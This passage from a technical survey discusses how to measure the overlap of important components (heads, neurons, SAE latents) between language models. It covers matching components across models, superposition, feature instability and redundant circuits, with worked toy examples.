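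Bootstrapping can also put an interval around the overlap between two models. One resamples the prompts, recomputes both lists and J, and after many repetitions takes the range containing the middle 95% of the values. With top-ten lists, this range will often cover several of the few values J can take. Resampling adds noise to lists that are already noisy, so the values tend to fall below the original J, particularly when each model gets its own resample. The interval also covers only uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not from the choice of attribution method.

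A third option is to repeat the search and keep only the components that most runs select, as Pomerants and colleagues did. In the example with p = 0.8, requiring at least three runs out of five keeps 94% of the true members and removes nearly all the wrong entries, as long as the same wrong entries rarely recur. Two identical models would then have a J of about 0.89 instead of 0.47. Requiring at least four runs would keep only 74% of the true members, and J would be 0.58. Both rules need five times the data, and averaging all of that data into one ranking might work as well.

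Filtering also biases the list towards components that matter on almost every prompt, which are often general-purpose, because it discards those that matter only on some. This could raise the overlap between two models even on unrelated tasks, so one would have to apply the same filter when measuring reference overlap.

A comparison of two models should report J between them, the repeat overlap of each model, and the reference overlap. Suppose J between the models is 0.60 and the reference overlap is 0.30. If repeat overlap is 0.62 in both models, the lists are about as similar as the measurement allows. If it is 0.95, the models overlap more than expected for unrelated tasks, but some of their top components really do differ. If it is only 0.35, the measurement can barely distinguish the same task from an unrelated one, and the J of 0.60 more likely comes from shared errors, for instance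 because both models were scored on the same prompts.

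## Whether a component in one model has a counterpart in another

Computing the overlap between two models' top-k sets requires a rule for when a component of model A counts as the same as a component of model B. Pandere and colleagues matched attention heads by number, which is reasonable for fine-tunes of one base model. Matching by number fails for separately trained models, even with the same architecture, because their numbering is arbitrary. If the architectures differ, the numbers don't correspond at all, and one model may lack the other's kind of component.

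### Identical functions with no overlap

A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Let model A compute

$$f(x) = 3\max(0, x) + 1\max(0, -x),$$

where neuron 1 is max(0, x) and neuron 2 is max(0, −x). Model B is a copy with the neurons swapped, so its neuron 1 is max(0, −x) and its neuron 2 is max(0, x), each with its original output weight. The two models give the same output for every x. On the inputs 2 and −2, disabling the max(0, x) neuron changes the output by 3 on average, and disabling the other changes it by 1. The top-1 set is therefore neuron 1 in model A and neuron 2 in model B. The Jaccard index, J, is 0, although the models do the same thing in the same way.

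Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write out the same symmetry for transformers. An MLP block computes $\phi(XW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, where $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$ replaces $W_1$ with $W_1P$, $b_1$ with $b_1P$ and $W_2$ with $P^\top W_2$, and leaves the output unchanged. Heads are interchangeable because a layer adds up their outputs, and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

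A layer with 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings. Suppose a model's top ten heads are in ten different layers of this size. If a copy's heads were randomly reordered within each layer, its top ten would share 10/12 of a head with the original's on average, for a J of about 0.05. Edges would match even less often, because an edge keeps its label only if the heads at both ends keep theirs, which has a probability of 1/144 for two heads in different layers.

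### Fine-tunes of one base model

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) gives direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning preserves the numbering. Wang compared the weights of eight base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Shuffling the neurons in one layer of a base model left the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding, but lowered the cosine similarity between its MLP weights and the tuned version's from about 1.000 to 0.002. Shuffling attention heads in three models lowered the similarity for attention weights from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

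The real models did not look like the shuffled ones, as they would have if fine-tuning had reassigned neurons or heads on a large scale. Wang's eight pairs include the Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B pairs, two of the three that Pandere and colleagues compared, so matching components by number was sound for those two pairs.

Matching components by number becomes less safe after heavier training. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math were made by further pretraining Qwen2.5 base models on code or mathematics. Their average cosines with those base models were 0.53 to 0.75, well above the values for shuffled weights, so many components probably still correspond to the base-model components with the same numbers. But when Wang gradually blended one layer of the 1.5B Coder model with the same layer of its base model, the prediction loss rose by as much as 9.09 nats, compared with at most 0.006 nats for four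 ordinary fine-tunes.

Similar weights also don't guarantee that a layer has the same function in both models. Every layer of Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its tuned version, but blending the two versions of the last layer raised the loss by 2.76 nats.

### Matching components by what they respond to

To compare separately trained models, researchers usually run both on the same text and record each component's activation at every token. Two neurons that are active on the same tokens have a high correlation and may be counterparts. A head outputs many numbers per token, so *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates every output of one model's heads with every output of the other's, then divides the resulting table into one block for each pair of heads.

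The next step is to turn correlations into a matching. Suppose two models have two neurons each, with these correlations:

| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Best-partner matching pairs each neuron in A with the most similar neuron in B. Here it pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average correlation of 0.875. One-to-one assignment uses every neuron once and maximises the total correlation. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825, because the other pairing averages 0.50.

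If the models differ in size, one-to-one assignment leaves some neurons without partners. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, allow neurons to split their match instead. Each of the $N_A$ neurons in model A distributes a weight of $1/N_A$ among the neurons in model B, and each of the $N_B$ neurons in B must receive $1/N_B$ in total. The score is

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},$$

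where $P_{ij}$ is the weight that neuron i in A gives to neuron j in B, and $\rho_{ij}$ is their correlation. For models of equal size, this is the average correlation under the best one-to-one assignment.

Khosla and Williams use three small networks to illustrate a defect of best-partner matching. Networks X and Y have three neurons each, with none in common, and network Z has copies of all six. Under best-partner matching, X and Y each have a perfect similarity of 1 to Z but a similarity of 0 to each other. A wide network can therefore look similar to almost any other network. Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 with each of the smaller networks.

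One can also match heads by their weights, without any text. Raw weights can't be compared directly, because multiplying a head's query weights by an invertible matrix and compensating in its key weights leaves its attention unchanged. Li and Shen instead compare two products of weights, one that determines where a head attends and one that determines what it writes. They first rotate one model's residual stream to fit the other's, then find the best one-to-one assignment of heads within each layer, which misses counterparts in other layers. In Trott's smallest Pythia models, the heads that attend to the preceding token tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random start.

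If the matching is one-to-one, we can replace each component on model A's list with its counterpart in B and compute J as usual. The matching must not use the attribution scores, because pairing components by attribution rank (highest with highest, and so on) would give a J of 1 for any two models.

### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder builds the correspondence into the components by learning one set of features from both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe it with two equations:

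$$h^A(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d^A_j + b^A, \qquad h^B(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d^B_j + b^B.$$

Here $h^A(x)$ and $h^B(x)$ are the two models' activations on text x, and $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. Feature j has one strength, $f_j(x)$, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each, $d^A_j$ and $d^B_j$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. If $d^B_j$ is close to zero, feature j appears to belong only to model A.

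A crosscoder can wrongly label a feature as specific to one model. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with the original penalty, which discourages long directions, and found 3,176 apparently chat-only features. But the penalty can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model has the feature, and the crosscoder can also store the same concept under another feature in the base model. To check, they scaled each feature's chat direction to best fit the base model's activations. A scale near zero, relative to the same fit in the chat model, confirms that the feature is specific to chat. Many of the 3,176 features failed this check. Limiting the number of active features directly, instead of penalising length, largely solved the problem.

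The opposite error is to exaggerate overlap. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) points out that crosscoder training favours shared features because they help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. On synthetic data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also produced more false positives. Researchers choose the number of reserved features before training, so the proportion of shared features in such a dictionary does not measure overlap.

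*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends joint training from single layers to whole circuits in pairs of large vision models. The method trains features across many layers of both models, then prunes them to obtain each model's circuit for recognising a class such as "rabbit". The features common to both circuits, typically a few hundred, produced 89 to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but were in only one model's circuit, so a component can have a counterpart that the other model doesn't use for the same task.

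These results also show that J might be a poor measure of how important the shared features are. If 300 features were in both circuits and another 300 in only one, J would be 0.5, even though the shared features accounted for nearly all of the models' performance. The accuracy figures call for some caution, because the training objective rewarded features for reproducing the models' outputs. However, the researchers also provide further evidence by transferring a class from one model to the other without any gradient training in the recipient.

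### Overlap created by the search

All of these methods search for similarity, so they will find some even between unrelated models. With 100 independent text samples, the correlation between two unrelated neurons is typically within about 0.1 of zero. But the best match among 98,304 unrelated neurons, the number in GPT-2 Medium, would have a correlation of about 0.4. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected maximum of M such comparisons can grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Deeper models can therefore look more similar just because they have more candidates to compare.

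More text reduces this noise, but unrelated components may still correlate because both respond to something common, such as punctuation. Different methods need different controls:

| Method | How it can create overlap | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Best partner | It takes the largest of many correlations and can reuse the same partner | Repeat the search on random mixtures of model B's neurons, or on a random dictionary |
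| One-to-one assignment | It takes the best of an enormous number of pairings | Choose the pairing on half of the text and score it on the other half |
| Soft matching | It also optimises the pairing, and can split matches | Shuffle the inputs and repeat the optimisation |
| Joint dictionary | Training rewards features that serve both models | Test on held-out text, and train another dictionary on mismatched inputs |

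To shuffle the inputs, one keeps model A's activations in order but randomly reorders model B's, so that A's response to one sentence lines up with B's response to another. One then repeats the entire search. After K shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K+1}.$$

The best real match should be compared with the best match in each shuffle, not with an average shuffled pair, because the best of many shuffled pairs would also score well above average. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise recomputes the maximum over all pairs of layers for every shuffle.

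The control can change the conclusion. Gröger and colleagues applied it to evidence that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the overlap in which inputs were close neighbours remained significant.

Even a matching that passes this test can pair general-purpose components, so one still needs to compute a reference overlap from unrelated tasks, using the same matching.

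### What recurs across models

Individual neurons rarely have close counterparts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random initializations, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they took the best correlation in each of the other four models and subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons from the same layers. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5.

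Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one GPT-2 Medium model qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold has no principled basis. Still, if a top-100 list were a typical sample of neurons, only one to four would have a counterpart by this standard. A real list might contain more, because universal neurons tend to have large weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating them significantly increases the loss, and that over 80% remain universal at later training checkpoints.

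Khosla and Williams found weaker but broader correspondence in image models. When they rotated one network's activations away from the original neuron axes, its matching score with another network fell steadily. This held across random initializations, architectures and datasets, so individual neurons correspond better than chance, even if few are close copies.

The roles of components seem to recur more reliably than their locations. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the correct name into sentences like the one about Mary and John after about 4 billion tokens, but stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 9 of layer 5 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", as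 head 0 of layer 11 began to promote it more. Permutation cannot explain these changes, because the numbering of heads is fixed within one training run. J would count them as lost overlap even though other heads took over the roles.

To check whether the algorithm for choosing the name had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect passed through each of its three main steps. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically during training. The same steps explained much of the behaviour in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although Pythia-160M did not use one type of head that the larger models used. This is good evidence that an algorithm recurs across one model family on one simple task. The researchers expect that harder tasks could allow more varied solutions.

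*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that, in models with about one billion parameters, the circuits for tasks made up of several simpler ones differ between architectures. It hypothesizes that in models of the same broad class, such circuits may consist of the same kind of head even when the specific circuits differ.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared two models with different kinds of components. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. The researchers trained a separate dictionary of features on each layer of both models, then found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature over one million tokens.

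| Where they looked for the best match | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Another dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another random start | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random dictionary | Below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

The ceiling is 0.806 rather than 1, because features vary even between dictionaries for the same model. By that standard, changing the architecture mattered little more than changing the random start. However, the comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so it had twice as many candidates. The strongest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291 against a random baseline of 0.078. Matched features were usually at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia most likely has its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba.

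The transformer and Mamba share an algorithm for continuing repeated text. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, both can predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Each stores information about a token together with what followed it, then retrieves that information when the first token reappears. The transformer uses one head to store the information at "Potter" and another to retrieve it. Mamba combines the two tokens at the position after "Potter" and carries the result forward in its state, mainly in layer 17. Mamba has no attention heads, so an overlap of numbered heads is undefined for this pair. The researchers instead traced the steps in Mamba by patching its activations, then compared them with the circuit that earlier studies had found in transformers.

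## Components that do several jobs

One component can do several jobs, so two components that correspond may still do different work. An attribution score measures the size of a component's effect but doesn't identify which job produced it.

### Superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it takes part in several unrelated computations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Each feature is then spread over several neurons, and each of those neurons also helps represent other features.

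*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how two neurons can represent three features. Each feature has a direction in the plane of the two neurons' activations, and the directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature's strength, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's coordinate on that neuron, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the totals for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If all three are equally strong, their contributions to the activations cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this case from one with no features. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are seldom present together.

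Now suppose that model A has one such triangle and model B has the same triangle turned by 30 degrees. The features are just as readable in B, but their coordinates differ:

| | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Feature 2 | −0.50 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| Feature 3 | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

Disabling a neuron lowers a feature's reading by the square of the feature's coordinate on that neuron. In B, disabling neuron 1 removes 75% of the reading of feature 1, and disabling neuron 2 removes 25%, so neuron 1 is the top neuron for that feature.

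Overlap can now be misleadingly high or low. If A's behaviour depends on feature 1 and B's on feature 2, neuron 1 ranks first in both models, so J@1 is 1. If both behaviours depend on feature 2, the top neuron is neuron 2 in A and neuron 1 in B, so J@1 is 0. Matching the neurons differently doesn't help, because swapping B's two neurons would make the lists agree for feature 2 but disagree for features 1 and 3, where they agreed before.

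Superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that these models show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with a toy model of it. Overlap scores have the same problem whether or not superposition occurs, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if two features each lie on their own neuron, rotating them together by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

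The top neurons for different concepts often overlap. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) listed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations on positive film reviews, and did the same for negative ones. The lists overlapped by more than 60%, compared with 30% for random lists of that length. They ranked neurons by activation rather than causal effect, and film reviews of both kinds have much in common, so some of this overlap is unsurprising. But they also found that the same neuron tended to activate in different ranges for different concepts, which an ordinary ablation score combines. Intervening only within one concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron.

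### Identical top-2 sets, different functions

Two models can even use the same neurons, with the same meanings, and compute different things from them. Suppose each model has 100 neurons, of which only a and b affect the output. Each of these two is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The first model computes a AND b, which is 1 only if both neurons are 1. The second computes a XOR b, which is 1 only if exactly one neuron is 1.

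| a, b | AND | AND with a set to zero | XOR | XOR with a set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing either a or b changes the first model's output on one of the four inputs and the second model's output on two. If the score is the average absolute change, a and b each score 0.25 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, and the other 98 neurons score 0 in both. The top-2 sets are therefore identical, so J = 1. Two randomly chosen pairs of neurons would match with probability 1 in 4,950. Yet the models give different outputs on three of the four inputs.

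A signed score would separate these two models. Zeroing a lowers the average output of the AND model by 0.25. In the XOR model it lowers the output on one input and raises it on another, for an average of zero. The signed average therefore gives the XOR model's two working neurons the same score as its 98 idle ones. But signed scores cannot separate AND from OR, which is 1 if at least one neuron is 1. Joint ablation, which disables both neurons at once, separates all three functions:

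| | AND | XOR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change from zeroing one neuron | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average fall in output from zeroing one neuron | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average fall in output from zeroing both | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In this example, ablations can recover the whole function. Zeroing both neurons gives the output for (0, 0). Zeroing only a gives the average of the outputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1), so we can work out the output for (0, 1). The other two outputs follow in the same way. However, the number of combinations doubles with every added component, reaching 1,024 for ten heads, and real components take many values besides zero and one.

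A functional transfer test could also tell the models apart, but only if it transfers the right part. Copying the values of a and b from the AND model into the XOR model on the same input would change nothing, because the values are the same in both. Copying the weights that combine a and b would leave the XOR model correct on only one input in four. Conversely, two models might both compute AND, while a stands for "the subject is plural" in one and "the text is French" in the other. Ablation could then give identical results in both models, and copying the weights would not reduce accuracy, but copying the activations would reveal the difference.

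### One head, different signals

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports a real attention head that uses different information on different prompts. The paper's method traces why a head attends from one position to another. A head compares the contents of the two positions, and the method splits this comparison into separate channels. It then estimates how much each earlier component contributed through each channel, and removes the largest contributions until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating the procedure for the components that sent these signals produces a circuit for a single prompt.

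Franco and colleagues built 3,000 name-completion prompts, with 15 wordings and two orders of names. The correct name comes first in one order ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to") and second in the other. They traced the prompts that each model completed correctly. GPT-2 small's circuits separated cleanly into one group for each order.

Head 9 of layer 9, which moves the correct name to the output, appeared in the most typical circuit of both groups. But the signals it received differed between the groups. Their cosine similarity was negative at the final word and near zero at the name. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it as the "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, head 9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that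 passed a statistical test, so the similarity scores are firmer evidence than the descriptions.

This head would count as shared in a list of heads, and it passes on the same kind of result for both orders. But it receives different information for each, so it meets only half of the standard for a shared role. Blocking the "second item" signal would presumably affect one order much more than the other.

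Different heads also received similar signals in one example, where the signals to head 2 of layer 3 for one order closely matched those to head 7 of layer 4 for the other.

Franco and colleagues could separate different kinds of prompts better by comparing connections instead of components, and better still by also comparing the channels. The groupings varied by model. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by wording, while Gemma-2 2B's did not clearly group by wording or name order. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components but partly different signals for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

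All these comparisons are within one model. If a head in GPT-2 small can take different inputs for two versions of the same task, a head could also take different inputs in a base model and its tuned version. Comparing the two models' channels might detect this difference, but computing J for their heads would not.

### Different arrangements in separately trained networks

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy models that differed only in their random seeds. The models had to reproduce 64 features, each present 10% of the time, using 8, 16 or 32 neurons. A toy model's weights show how each feature is spread over its neurons. For each neuron in one model, the researchers looked for the neuron in the other with the most similar weights on the features that both models represented. For almost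 all neurons, even the best match had a correlation below 0.5.

Their theory explains why matching scores fall even when both models represent the same features. If each neuron in one model represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the correlation between the best-matched neurons is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features.

Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model to separate the features again. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, converts a model's activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list:

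$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Latents are the most common kind of learned feature.

With 16 or 32 neurons, the toy models' latents matched much better than their neurons did. With 8, they matched worse, perhaps because the two models represented few of the same features. In image classifiers trained from different seeds, comparing latents instead of neurons improved the match in the deeper of two layers for both architectures tested, but worsened it in the earlier layer of one. The toy models are clear evidence that separate training can arrange the same features differently. The evidence from the image classifiers is weaker, because their true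 features are unknown and, as Longon and colleagues acknowledge, an SAE might create some of the similarity.

### Ranking learned features instead

These results suggest scoring latents instead of neurons and comparing the top-k sets. A latent often has a clearer meaning than a neuron, but it is part of the SAE, not the model, and training another SAE can produce different latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

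If a researcher made one top-k list from each SAE, and the lists were typical samples of the latents, at most 42% of the entries would match in Pythia (J = 0.27) and at most 30% in Llama (J = 0.18), even though both lists in each comparison came from the same model.

The lists would probably overlap more than that, because the latents that matter most seem to be the more stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, which would give a J of 0.60 for typical samples. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They did not rank latents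 by their effect on a particular task, so the repeat overlap of such lists has yet to be measured.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. An older type, which penalises activity instead, had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. More training made the TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

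As a group, unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. Two researchers could therefore find the same region important but have no latents in common within it. This agreement would show up in a comparison of the regions their top latents span, but not in J.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible latents either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well, but by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, one type shared only 2% of its latents with the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The result depends heavily on how strict the matching is. At 5 million tokens,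 matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but a partner chosen this way can have an unrelated meaning. In another type of SAE, a latent for medical words had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Two further problems come from how SAEs divide up concepts. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller one. Suppose model A's SAE has one latent for capital cities and model B's has four, one for each of four continents. If each model's circuit contains all its capital-city latents, one-to-one matching can pair only one of B's four with A's, and J is at most 0.25. Splitting can also push a concept off a top-k list, since four latents with an effect of 0.2 each may all fall below a cutoff that one latent with an effect of 0.8 would clear. In feature absorption,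 a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A latent for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent does. The general latent then scores too low on prompts about lions.

Even a latent with the right direction may fail to activate when its feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which 22 latents closely matched known features, with cosine similarities above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of them never activated on their feature, and in a degraded SAE, up to 17 never did. Ablating an inactive latent has no effect, so two SAEs could contain the same directions and still produce different top-k sets.

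Learned features also fail to reconstruct part of a model's activations. In one circuit-tracing study that Shi and colleagues cite, 39% of the influence on the output, weighted by path strength, passed through this unreconstructed part. Two models could therefore share every top feature and still differ there.

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models, so researchers don't have to match two separate sets of latents. But it can still split features, and training with another seed might produce a different dictionary. Researchers who compare models by their latents should therefore train several dictionaries and report how much the same model's top-k lists overlap across them.

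### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the outputs of MLP blocks. They instead used the activations inside the block, before the final matrix mixes them. The block's nonlinear function acts on each of these neurons separately, which favors aligning features with individual neurons. The block's outputs lack this pressure because the final matrix has already mixed the activations.

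They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. Circuits made of internal activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of block outputs. When they scored neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the behaviour. SAE latents had no clear advantage over neurons.

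The neurons also had recognisable roles in a harder task. The instruction-tuned Llama was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

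Neurons have practical advantages over latents for comparing a base model with its tuned version. They don't depend on the seed of a second network, leave no reconstruction error, and keep their indices through ordinary fine-tuning. But the neurons in a small circuit may each have more than one job. The "Dallas" group included a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the group that produces "Austin" included one for words ending in "un". Either could be in another model's top-k set because of its other job. The AND and XOR models also have perfectly sparse circuits, with two neurons each. A sparse circuit can also be incomplete, as Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were for most prompts.

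## Why low overlap does not show different mechanisms

Noisy rankings and unmatched components can lower the overlap between two models. But even with precise rankings and perfectly matched components, a low Jaccard index (J) would not show that the models work differently. A network often contains several sets of components that are each enough for the same behaviour, so a search that returns only one set per model could return different sets for two models that work the same way.

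### Redundant components

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. The inputs of an OR gate behave like backup heads. Corrupting only one changes nothing, so gradient methods that estimate the effect of corrupting each edge miss them all. Methods that prune edges one after another usually keep a single input, since the last one left becomes essential. Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run finds every input of an OR gate but misses those of AND gates. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

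Redundant edges can give a model many equally good circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose a behaviour needs 10 particular edges and one edge from each of 20 pairs. Every minimal circuit then has 30 edges, and there are 2²⁰ (about a million) of them. Two searches that choose at random within each pair share 20 edges on average, so J is about 20/40, or 0.5. If they choose differently in every pair, J is 10/50, or 0.2, even though both circuits come from the same model.

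A component's ablation score also depends on the rest of the model, because other components can compensate when researchers disable it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports incomplete compensation for individual heads across model sizes and families. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the right answer in two models, but other components make up 0.8 of the loss in one and 0.2 in the other. The head then scores 0.2 and 0.8, and may be in the top ten for only one model.

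Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are not idle spares. In each of four chat models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much 81 later components contributed. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those were "counterweights", whose contribution rose as the signal fell.

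On this account, ablation reveals an opposing effect that was already present. In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing names, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fitted the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. The 81 components were chosen for their links to words like "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But if the account is right, the compensating components belong to the normal mechanism, and a list that omits them is incomplete. Zeroing, averaging and swapping activations also remove different amounts of the signal, so two models' ablation scores may differ only because different methods were used.

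### Many circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different-looking circuits do different things, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers matched word lengths across the bands so that only word frequency differed.

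The circuits were extracted with ACDC, which starts from the full network and removes each edge whose corruption changes the output by less than a set amount. Three runs for each of the five conditions in each of the five models gave 75 circuits. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

The average J between two circuits for the same band ranged from 0.39 in the largest model to 0.80 in the smallest. For circuits from different bands, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The gap between these averages was at most 0.03 but statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency did affect which edges ACDC kept. Someone who looked only at the structure might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

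The functional tests suggest a shared mechanism despite the low overlap. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that ACDC found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found for just one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, edges found for just one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own.

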